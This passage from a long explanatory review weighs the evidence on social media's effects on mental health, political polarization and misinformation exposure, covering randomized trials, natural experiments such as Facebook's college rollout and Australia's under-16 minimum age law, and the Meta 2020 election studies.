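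Ferguson's estimate of 0.088 gives a smaller but still noticeable drop, from 7.7% to about 6.5%. The Facebook experiment's estimate of 0.060 gives 6.8%. In a population of one million, the three estimates imply about 27,000, 12,000 and 8,000 fewer people below the cutoff. Ferguson's confidence interval corresponds to a range of 5.2% to 7.9%, so his data are consistent with anything from a slight increase in depression to nearly the whole benefit that Haidt and Rausch claim.

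All of these figures assume that:

- everyone's score moves by the same amount, including the scores of people close to the cutoff;
- volunteers in trials, mostly students, respond as the whole population would;
- the people who make up the national average use social media enough to have something to cut back;
- a higher score on the questionnaire means less depression, and not merely a better mood or a wish to please the researchers.

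The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If mostly people who were already doing well benefit, the average can rise by 0.22 while the number of depressed people stays the same. If the benefit goes mainly to people just below the cutoff, that number could fall by more than a third. The reverse calculation also assumes that returning to social media does exactly as much harm as leaving it did good.

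*Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* concludes that a short-term reduction in social media use could plausibly prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms, about half the reduction that Haidt and Rausch suggest. It bases this figure on an effect on depression of the same size, 0.22, and an estimate of how common social media use is worldwide.

### Who took part, and what they expected

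We can learn little from these experiments about the teenagers at the centre of the dispute. Every sample that Burnell and colleagues pooled consisted of college students or adults, with an average age of 23, and the UK government's review also found no trials on healthy adolescents. Odgers and two colleagues report in *We don’t know how social media bans will affect youth* that the experiments excluded anyone young enough to fall under the new age limits. According to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*, they reviewed 40 experiments, and the youngest participant in any of them was 16.

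Younger teenagers could benefit more than students do from quitting or cutting back if early adolescence is a vulnerable period, as Haidt and Rausch believe. But they could also lose more if they have fewer other ways to reach their friends.

The UK government has since tested restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds. Some families limited social media to 15 minutes a day, some blocked it from 9pm to 7am, and others removed the apps altogether. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports that families found the overnight curfew easiest to keep and most consistently reported better sleep under it. But the sample was small and the evidence came from the families' own accounts. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) states that the study could not establish cause and effect.

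Most of the participants in the experiments also came from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut back for two weeks. *Nature* accepted the study in principle before the main data collection, so the results should be published even if they are dull. The researchers scheduled that work for all of 2026, with a second round of peer review to follow.

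Expectations are a problem in nearly all of these trials because participants know they are using social media less, whereas patients in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it. Participants who have heard for years that social media is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being* rated 22 of 23 studies as low quality, largely because participants were not blinded and because of how researchers had selected them. Odgers and her colleagues argue that the results were unimpressive even though expectations favoured a positive result. Eight of their 40 experiments found no effect and another eight found that people felt worse.

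### Quitting is not the opposite of joining

Participants' expectations probably make quitting look more beneficial than it is, but other features of the trials could hide some of the harm of social media.

Experiments in which people quit social media can miss its effects because of hysteresis, which means that removing a cause does not undo its effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate this with the language-learning app Duolingo. If people who had used it for years to learn Spanish stopped for a week, they would still speak Spanish about as well as before. It would be absurd to conclude that Duolingo had taught them nothing, but a trial in which long-time users give up social media for a week relies on the same reasoning.

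A girl who joined Instagram at 12 may have learned to compare her looks with other people's, and three weeks away at 19 may not break the habit. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Chris Felton writes that researchers would need to compare two years of use with none to learn whether social media harmed 16-year-olds who joined at 14. The trials instead compare two years and three weeks of use with two years of use followed by three weeks off.

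Short trials can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a trial of that length would make smoking look beneficial.

Hysteresis explains how social media could do great harm even if quitting helps only a little, so the trials are weaker evidence that social media is safe. But this doesn't make them evidence of harm, because quitting would also help only a little if social media did little harm in the first place. The argument also creates a problem for supporters of age limits. If the harm is hard to undo, taking social media away from teenagers who already use it may help them much less than keeping younger children from starting.

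### One person quitting and everyone quitting

In most trials, participants give up social media while nearly all of their friends stay on it. Felton calls what these trials measure a local effect, the difference between how a person fares if she alone quits and how she fares if nobody does. The global effect is the difference between how people fare if everyone quits and how they fare if nobody does, and it matters more for evaluating a law or understanding the history of the 2010s.

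Suppose a student scores 20 on a depression scale while she and her friends all use social media. If she quits alone, she no longer sees the posts that upset her, but she misses her friends' plans, and her score stays at 20. If they all quit and start to meet in person, her score falls to 15. A trial in which only she quit would find no effect, even though a rule that covered the whole group would have lowered her score by 5 points.

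Felton describes several ways other people's social media use could still affect someone who has quit. Her friends may show her posts on their own phones, or their low mood may spread to her. News outlets may publish gloomier stories because those reach more people online. He compares her to the only person who stops smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, though he says he is not suggesting social media is as harmful as tobacco.

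The effect of everyone quitting could also be worse than the effect of one person quitting. Someone who quits alone may still hear about parties from friends who stayed, but would lose that source of news if everybody left.

The best evidence that the difference matters comes from a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. They asked US college students how much money they would want to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which suggests that students value both. When the researchers asked the same question but supposed that most other students on campus would give up the app too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average students would have paid to be rid of it. More than half said they would prefer a world without the app (58% for Instagram and 57% for TikTok).

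Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap, because each student stays on the app mainly to avoid being left out. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) concludes that the platforms make people who don't use them worse off. He also describes an experiment in which people were happier during a month without Facebook but still demanded a significant sum to stay off it for another month. The popularity of these apps is therefore poor evidence that their users are better off with them.

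The students' prices show that many would welcome a collective exit, but they do not measure mental health. A student might want to be rid of TikTok because it wastes time, without being depressed by it. The students were also guessing about life on a campus where everyone had quit, which they had never experienced.

As a remedy, Felton proposes randomizing whole groups. Researchers could encourage all the pupils at some schools to stay off social media for years, starting before they join it, and give pupils at other schools no such encouragement. He expects that many pupils would join anyway, and that friendships between pupils at different schools would make the comparison less clear.

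## Natural experiments: Facebook's launch, broadband and age limits

Felton's proposed school experiment would be slow and hard to carry out, but Facebook's early growth was close to the same experiment in reverse. Between February 2004 and September 2006, the company opened its site to one group of American colleges after another, and most students signed up soon after their college got access.

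### Difference-in-differences

Economists usually analyse such launches with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose 20% of students at College A are depressed in one year and 26% in the next, after Facebook has arrived. At College B, which doesn't have Facebook yet, the share rises from 15% to 18%. Subtracting B's rise of 3 percentage points from A's rise of 6 gives an estimated effect of 3 points. College A's 6-point rise alone would overstate the effect because depression was rising at College B too, and the 8-point gap between the colleges in the second year would overstate it because College A had more depressed students to begin with.

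The colleges can start from different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook the share would have risen by the same amount at both. If depression at College A was going to rise 5 points anyway, Facebook's real effect would be 1 point, but the economist would still report 3. Researchers can partly check this assumption by looking at whether the two groups moved together in the years before Facebook arrived.

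### Facebook at American colleges

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, determined when Facebook reached 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which used to list them. They combined these dates with the National College Health Assessment, a survey that drew more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008. They built an index of poor mental health from the survey's questions on depression, anxiety, eating disorders and treatment.

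After Facebook arrived at a college, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations relative to students at colleges that did not yet have it. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is roughly 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers convert the effect to a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from 25%. The effect was about a fifth as large as the effect of losing a job.

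Facebook launched first at larger and more selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. That difference would bias the estimate only if mental health trends at the colleges had also differed. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of this in the eight semesters before Facebook arrived, and the estimate fell only to 0.077 when they allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend. They also compared students at the same college in the same semester whose access to Facebook had lasted for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. This comparison, which doesn't depend on parallel trends between colleges, suggested that the harm grew with exposure. Another cause could explain these results only if it had reached the same colleges in the same order.

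The study also avoids two weaknesses of the trials in which people quit. It measures the effect of joining, so it captures harm that quitting doesn't reverse, and it covers whole colleges, so it includes any spillover to students without an account. Braghieri and colleagues estimate an effect on severe depression of 0.07, close to the 0.09 for feeling depressed that an earlier experiment found when people left Facebook for a month. They take this as a hint that most of the harm came from students' own use rather than from everyone else's, though they warn that the two studies differ in many ways. If quitting trials missed most of the harm, we would expect this study to find a much larger effect than they did, so the similar estimates are some evidence against that.

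The researchers favour social comparison as the explanation for Facebook's harm. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or belonged to no fraternity or sorority. These students might have felt left out when they saw other people's parties. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about their peers' drinking, but not about their peers' use of other drugs.

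Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. This assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for fifteen years and did not build up with use, and their own results cast doubt on the second assumption. Students in 2005 were also older than the girls at the centre of the dispute, and they used Facebook on computers, without the algorithmic video feeds that worry critics today. Although the study is the best evidence that a social network has harmed the mental health of a whole community, it is therefore weak evidence about how TikTok affects 13-year-olds.

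### Broadband as a stand-in

No later platform had a staggered launch like Facebook's, since anyone with a phone could download Instagram or TikTok. Economists have instead studied broadband, or high-speed internet, which reached some places years before others.

Most of these studies find harm, often concentrated among girls and women. In Germany, Marta Golin found that broadband worsened women's mental health but not men's. Emily McDool and colleagues found that English children in neighbourhoods with faster connections were less satisfied with several aspects of their lives, especially their appearance, with a larger effect for girls. *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* uses Spanish hospital records and finds more diagnoses among girls, but not boys, where fast connections spread. For *Lost in the Net* (2025), Dante Donati and three colleagues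 matched Italian hospital records to the arrival of broadband in each municipality. According to Columbia Business School, where Donati teaches, diagnoses of mental disorders rose, particularly among people who were younger when broadband arrived.

*Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026) used school surveys from 2009 to 2019. Teenagers in states with more broadband spent more time online. A one-standard-deviation increase in access was associated with a relative increase of 9.3 to 16.5% in the share who had thought about suicide. If 15% of teenagers had such thoughts before, between 16.4% and 17.5% would have them afterwards. The rise was steepest among girls, who also reported more cyberbullying and more dissatisfaction with their bodies, while boys slept less.

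By contrast, *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing* (Johnson and Persico, 2024) found that between 2000 and 2008 a 10% increase in the share of a US county's residents with access to broadband reduced suicides by about 1%. This doesn't contradict the other American paper, which Kathryn Johnson also co-wrote, because the fall in suicides was concentrated among people aged 25 to 64, in places where broadband had brought jobs and reduced poverty, and much of it came before social media was widespread.

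The two results illustrate why broadband is an imperfect stand-in for social media. A fast connection also brings video games, pornography, streaming and online shopping, and it can change whether a teenager's parents have work. *The Effect of Broadband Internet on Mental Health-Related Disability Insurance Claims* (Guerrico and Tojerow, 2025) found that broadband raised these claims among adults in Belgium by 31%, from a very low base, so its effects are not limited to teenagers on Instagram. Cyberbullying and dislike of one's own body sound like effects of social media. But the broadband studies can't separate social media from the rest of the internet, so a government that restricted only social media could not count on reversing the whole effect.

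### Australia's minimum age

Australia has since created a natural experiment on social media itself. In November 2024, Parliament passed a law setting a minimum age of 16, which took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

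The Australian government acted while researchers still disagreed. Stevens, Radunz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the debate*, quote the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that "social media is doing social harm to our children". The case for the law rested on more than depression. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), a medical journal's editorial, cites a government-commissioned study which found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. Of those users, about 70% had seen harmful content and 14% had experienced grooming. These figures do not show how much a ban would reduce children's exposure to such harms.

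Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. That number overstates the law's effectiveness, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones. The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards (*Early days, early insights*, 2026).

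| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Had a parent who did not know of their recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Use fell less than account-holding partly because anyone can legally watch YouTube without logging in. Children who kept their accounts seldom needed technical tricks, and few used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly. An earlier compliance report, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), found that some platforms let children repeat an age check until they passed it.

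Some children shifted to services the law did not cover, such as Pinterest, where use rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Boys used social media less often than before, but girls, the group that most worries researchers, used it as often as before and sent more messages.

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65% said the law had not affected them. These answers are almost no evidence about whether social media harms children, because the share with an account fell by only about 10 percentage points. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, the average over all children would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 803 to detect. eSafety says that the conditions for judging the law's effects do not yet exist.

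### What a ban without a comparison group can show

Even with full compliance, the official evaluation could not easily show what the law caused. The law applied to every Australian child from the same day, so eSafety has no untreated group for comparison. A 12-year-old girl who joins the study will be 14 when it ends, and her mood and habits would have changed over those years even without the law. In its *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), eSafety therefore promises better evidence that the law contributed to a change than that it caused one.

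The evaluators took their only baseline measurement weeks before the law began, whereas Braghieri and colleagues could check eight semesters of earlier trends. eSafety also expects to lose about half the sample at each survey wave, which would leave about 500 of the original 4,121 children after three more waves. The study lasts two years, but eSafety thinks some benefits may take five to ten years to appear.

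Researchers have several substitutes for an untreated group, but each has a weakness. eSafety plans to compare children who give up their accounts with those who don't, but the children choose which group they are in, so the comparison is confounded in the same way as the cohort studies. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 365 adolescents just before the law and found that 75% of social media users meant to carry on, with or without an account. It offers slight reassurance about confounding, because those who meant to stop were not clearly more or less anxious or depressed than the others. The same team is following adolescents over four surveys to see what happened next.

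*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be nearly alike except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in social media use at the sixteenth birthday would be an effect of the law. The study estimated that the law reduced the chance of daily use by 5 points, but the confidence interval ran from a 92-point reduction to an 83-point increase, which rules out almost nothing. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to the threshold to be included, and the researchers had planned the study to detect a drop of 45 points.

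In the simpler figures from Barnes and colleagues, more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. But daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. A difference-in-differences calculation on these numbers gives a reduction of 18 percentage points, which is not negligible. The estimate needs caution because the researchers reported the figures only as description, the older group had about 100 members, and some of them had just turned 16 and could now open accounts legally. Daily use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds.

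Neither comparison provides much evidence about wellbeing. A comparison by age has the further problem that, if the law works partly by changing what whole groups of friends do, it will also affect 16-year-olds with younger friends.

Stevens and colleagues recommend comparing Australia with similar countries without a ban, such as New Zealand, Canada, Britain and the United States. School phone bans in the United States allow a similar comparison between states, because 21 states enforced them in autumn 2025 and others did not. Saffer (2026), in *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, found no improvement in students' mental health so far, but had little data from after the bans began.

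### Other countries and the missing plan to measure

Fewer countries without a ban remain available for comparison, much as colleges without Facebook ran out by the end of 2005. In July 2026, *Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Restrictions and the Policy Cycle* (Flew, 2026) reported that Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, China and Brazil had adopted comparable measures and that at least 24 other countries were considering them. Britain, which is on Stevens's list of comparison countries, announced its own ban for under-16s in June.

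France's parliament voted on 21 July 2026 to bar under-15s from social media, starting with new accounts in September. The Constitutional Council struck the ban down on 14 August, according to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026). The Council accepted that protecting minors was a legitimate aim, but found that the ban restricted free expression more than that aim required, because it treated all platforms alike, whatever their features, content or risks, and ignored children's individual circumstances. The law also required every user to prove their age without sufficient privacy safeguards. The president's office announced a new draft, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026). A law that distinguishes platforms by risk would need evidence about particular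 features, but most of the research measures social media as a whole.

Many researchers object less to the bans than to the way governments introduced them. Stevens and colleagues write that the evaluation would have been better designed and had better baseline data if the Australian government had worked closely with researchers beforehand. Holly Bear, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that "rigorous evaluation must be built in from the outset" of any restriction.

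Australia did have a plan to study the ban. eSafety recruited a large sample, brought in Stanford University's Social Media Lab and gave outside academics the right to publish whatever they find. But more than a year passed between the vote and the start date, and the government could have used that time to collect several rounds of data or to arrange a staggered start. If the law had begun in some states a year before others, researchers could have compared them as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges, and the last states would still have had their ban by the end of 2026. Whether Australia was right to act on the evidence it had is a separate question.

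## Experiments on political polarization

The largest experiments on social media have been about politics. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram.

Many critics believe that the platforms divide people by showing them mostly posts from their own side ("echo chambers") and by promoting hostile posts because those hold attention. Americans have become more hostile to the other party. The economist Cunningham, writing days after the first experimental results came out, estimates that US affective polarization grew by 1.1 standard deviations over forty years. The experiments tested whether a different feed, or no feed at all, would reduce that hostility.

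### Five experiments with Meta

Meta paid for the research but could not block publication, and the academics registered their plans in advance. The five trials were as follows.

| Change | Participants | Length | What changed on screen | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Facebook and Instagram users, enough to detect an effect of 0.032 standard deviations | Three months | On Facebook, 15% more political content, 69% more from untrustworthy sources, 43% less uncivil content | No significant change |
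| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 Facebook users | Three months | Share of like-minded posts 36.2% instead of 53.7% | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | Facebook users, from a pool of 193,880 who consented | Three months | Less than half as much political news, 31% less from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
| No political ads | 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users | Six weeks | Political ads disappeared | No detectable change |
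| Account deactivated | 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users | Six weeks, against one week for the comparison group | No feed | Down 0.031 (Facebook) and 0.030 (Instagram) standard deviations, neither significant |

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial of a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Figures in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) imply that participants spent about a fifth less time on the platform than the comparison group. The content in the chronological feed was more civil but less reliable. The feed did not measurably change affective polarization, political knowledge or issue polarization, which is the distance between the two parties' supporters on policy.

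In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how common echo chambers were. The median American user got 50.4% of posts from sources that shared their politics and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. Only about one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Political posts made up 7% of what the median user saw.

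The researchers then ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of half the participants, who saw 92 such posts on a typical day instead of 143. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than opposing sources did, and participants reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. None of 272 subgroup comparisons was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

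In the trial without reshared posts, participants knew less about the news afterward, because most political news on Facebook arrives through reshares. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation consented, so the participants may not have been typical users.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads and detected no effect on polarization, turnout or views of the candidates. One likely reason is that campaigns aimed most presidential ads at their own supporters, often to raise money.

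*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results of the deactivation trial, which also found a slight improvement in people's mood. Leaving Facebook most clearly reduced political participation, as people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. It had no significant effect on turnout or on belief that the election was legitimate.

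### How much the null results rule out

These null results mean that the estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from chance, not that the effects were exactly zero. How large an effect they rule out depends on the width of their confidence intervals. Cunningham reports that in the three trials that changed the feed, the intervals for affective polarization extended about 0.03 standard deviations either side of estimates smaller than 0.03, so an effect much above 0.06 is unlikely. Affective polarization grew by almost 0.03 a year on average, so a few months of a different feed undid at most about two years of growth.

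The result for leaving Facebook is less clearly null. Before the correction for multiple tests, its confidence interval ran from −0.062 to just below zero. Allcott and colleagues cite a somewhat lower estimate of the long-term trend, 0.021 standard deviations a year. At that rate, if the effect is real, five weeks away from Facebook reversed about a year and a half of growth in polarization. The researchers reasonably call this small relative to the long-term trend, but the lack of statistical significance does not rule out an effect.

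People often cite an earlier experiment as evidence that Facebook does polarize its users. Before the 2018 midterm elections, researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a month and found that an index of polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham points out that about half of that fall came from one question, which asked how often participants had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. That question measures what people read more than how they feel about their opponents. The experiment's two measures of affective polarization did not change significantly, which is consistent with the 2020 trial.

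Large changes to a feed might barely affect attitudes because Facebook is only one of many sources of political information. People who left it still reported getting political information about 25 times a week from other sources, only 4% less often than the comparison group. Persuasion is also difficult in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when most people have already taken sides.

Social media is accused of increasing polarization over many years, through whole circles of friends and several platforms at once. Cunningham roughly adjusts for the differences between these conditions and a trial's, and guesses that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such a trial would measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6, or between a quarter and just over half of the growth in polarization over forty years. An effect of 0.06, about the largest consistent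 with the trials, could account for all of that growth.

Cunningham still doubts that social media was the main cause. Affective polarization had been growing for about twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and there has been no consistent rise in other countries. This evidence is less precise than a randomized experiment, but it is more directly about the change in polarization across the country.

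For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in like-minded content, not an increase. They warn that an increase might raise polarization more than a reduction lowers it. The political scientist Munger objected that the first results appeared 32 months after the experiments, by which time TikTok had changed how social media worked.

### Meta's emergency changes to the feed

In the chronological trial, the comparison group kept Facebook's normal feed, but Meta was changing that feed during the study. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that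 untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the 69% increase for the chronological feed in the table. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may have caused much of that difference. If so, Facebook's ordinary algorithm compares less favourably with a chronological feed than the trial suggested.

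The criticism is weaker for polarization. If the measures also made the normal feed less divisive, the trial compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm and could have missed harm that the usual algorithm does. Bagchi and colleagues raise this possibility, but they measured the trustworthiness of news, not people's attitudes. Measures introduced after the election also can't explain the deactivation result, because Meta restored those accounts on 4 November, the day after the vote. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

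Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different alternative to Facebook's ranking might have given different results. This acknowledgment does not answer Bagchi and colleagues' objection that the normal feed itself changed partway through the study. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who had both worked on the project, strongly disagreed with the broader charge that it had given Meta control over the coding of variables, but they agreed that companies have too much power over access to data.

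Critics argued in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Nyhan and colleagues disclosed that they used a Facebook classifier to decide which sources were like-minded. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the collaboration as its official rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

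### Experiments on X without the platform's help

Other researchers have since found ways to experiment without a company's permission. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered each participant's feed on X, formerly Twitter, in real time. A language model checked every political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that showed at least four.

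The experiment ran in the summer of 2024. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved the flagged posts far down some participants' feeds for a week and added more of them to other participants' feeds. Comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 degrees (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval comes close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because two separate experiments found effects of similar size in opposite directions. The researchers equate each effect to at least three years of the national trend in polarization. About three-quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience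 of X, so their expectations probably explain little of the result.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that the hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, and that demoting them did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X. A platform might therefore be able to demote such posts without losing much business.

This work conflicts less with the results of Guess and colleagues than an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested by saying that it directly challenges them. Chronological order removed uncivil posts from Facebook but added political ones, and the two changes may have cancelled out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile posts. They also recruited only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. They measured warmth towards the opposing party, rather than the gap in warmth towards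 the two parties, on the day after the experiment ended. The effect might have faded a week later, or grown if the exposure had continued.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Some users therefore switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others switched the opposite way.

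People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of policy priorities and views on current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off also moved slightly toward conservatism, by 0.017 standard deviations. The p-value for that result (0.453) implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the liberal shift of about 0.12 that would have reversed the effect of switching on.

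Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect by changing whom people follow. It showed users more posts from conservative activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then stay in their feeds even without the algorithm. This hysteresis could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on polarization when they switched the algorithm off on Facebook.

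The two groups may also have responded differently because they were made up of different kinds of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have been to college. The researchers found the same pattern after adjusting for such differences, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could also contribute.

Affective polarization did not change in either group. The study is evidence that an algorithm can shift political opinions, but not that X's algorithm made people dislike the other party more. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite it to argue that the effects of algorithms on both political opinions and polarization are very likely asymmetrical, but it supports the claim only for opinions.

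### Effects that trials on individuals can miss

Like most of the mental health trials, these experiments assigned individuals to treatment while most of their friends carried on as usual. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that such trials can miss collective effects, which arise from how people influence each other.

Their main example is the Facebook voting message, which brought about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 more through friends, for a total of 340,000. The experiment involved 61 million people, so the direct effect was about one extra vote per thousand people. The deactivation trial could only rule out effects on turnout above about 1.6 percentage points, roughly 16 times the direct effect of the voting message. A trial of that size could easily fail to detect an effect of 340,000 votes, most of which would come from people who weren't surveyed.

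Spillover can also shrink the difference between the groups within a trial. A participant with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. In the trial by Nyhan and colleagues, some of the posts available to participants came from friends whose own feeds hadn't changed. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could not show how news coverage might change if Facebook disappeared.

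This is a good reason not to treat the null results as proof that social media does not polarize societies, but it isn't evidence that social media does. In the voting experiment, the researchers looked for extra votes among friends and found them, whereas the Meta trials did not measure whether hostility spread among friends. It might, since people can pick up contempt for the other party from their friends. But an angry post can also put people off, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that feedback sometimes dampens or even reverses an effect.

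The size of the individual effect still matters. If a feed made each user 0.03 standard deviations more polarized and the effect spread among friends as voting did, the total would be about 0.17 standard deviations, or 15% of the growth in polarization over forty years. If the individual effect were zero, friends would have nothing to pass on, and any harm would have to come from another route, such as changes in how politicians campaign.

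Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect the flaws in these trials to hide effects more often than they exaggerate them. They may be right, but if every null result counts as a hidden effect, no trial on individuals could count against the claim that social media polarizes. A fair test must be able to produce evidence for or against that claim. They propose one that would assign whole networks of friends or online communities to different versions of a platform, similar to Felton's school experiment. They say companies have long tested their own products this way, yet the studies with Meta assigned individuals.

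A trial on individuals is the right evidence for some decisions. For example, if a law gave every user the right to a chronological feed and only some people used it, they would be in a situation much like that of the participants in the trial by Guess and colleagues. That trial gives little reason to expect them to become less hostile. A law that changed the ranking for everyone could have quite different effects, and none of these experiments tested such a change.

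## Measurements of exposure to misinformation

The feed experiments measured attitudes, but the alarm about misinformation, the third alleged harm, also depends on how much false content exists and who sees it. In public debate, people often cite a figure for how much false content circulates as if it showed how many people see it, or whether it changes what they believe and do.

The number of misinformation posts can fall without a lasting fall in engagement with misinformation. When Facebook acted against vaccine misinformation during the pandemic, posts fell by 51% on anti-vaccine pages and by 63% in anti-vaccine groups, compared with projections from earlier trends. Yet *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) found no sustained fall in engagement (likes, comments and shares) with anti-vaccine content, and people who wanted such content still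 found it.

### Who sees false content

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on exposure and concluded that most people see little false or extremist content. They think much of the alarm comes from reporting how many people saw such content without reporting how much else they saw. For example, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election. Newspapers repeated that number widely, but the posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

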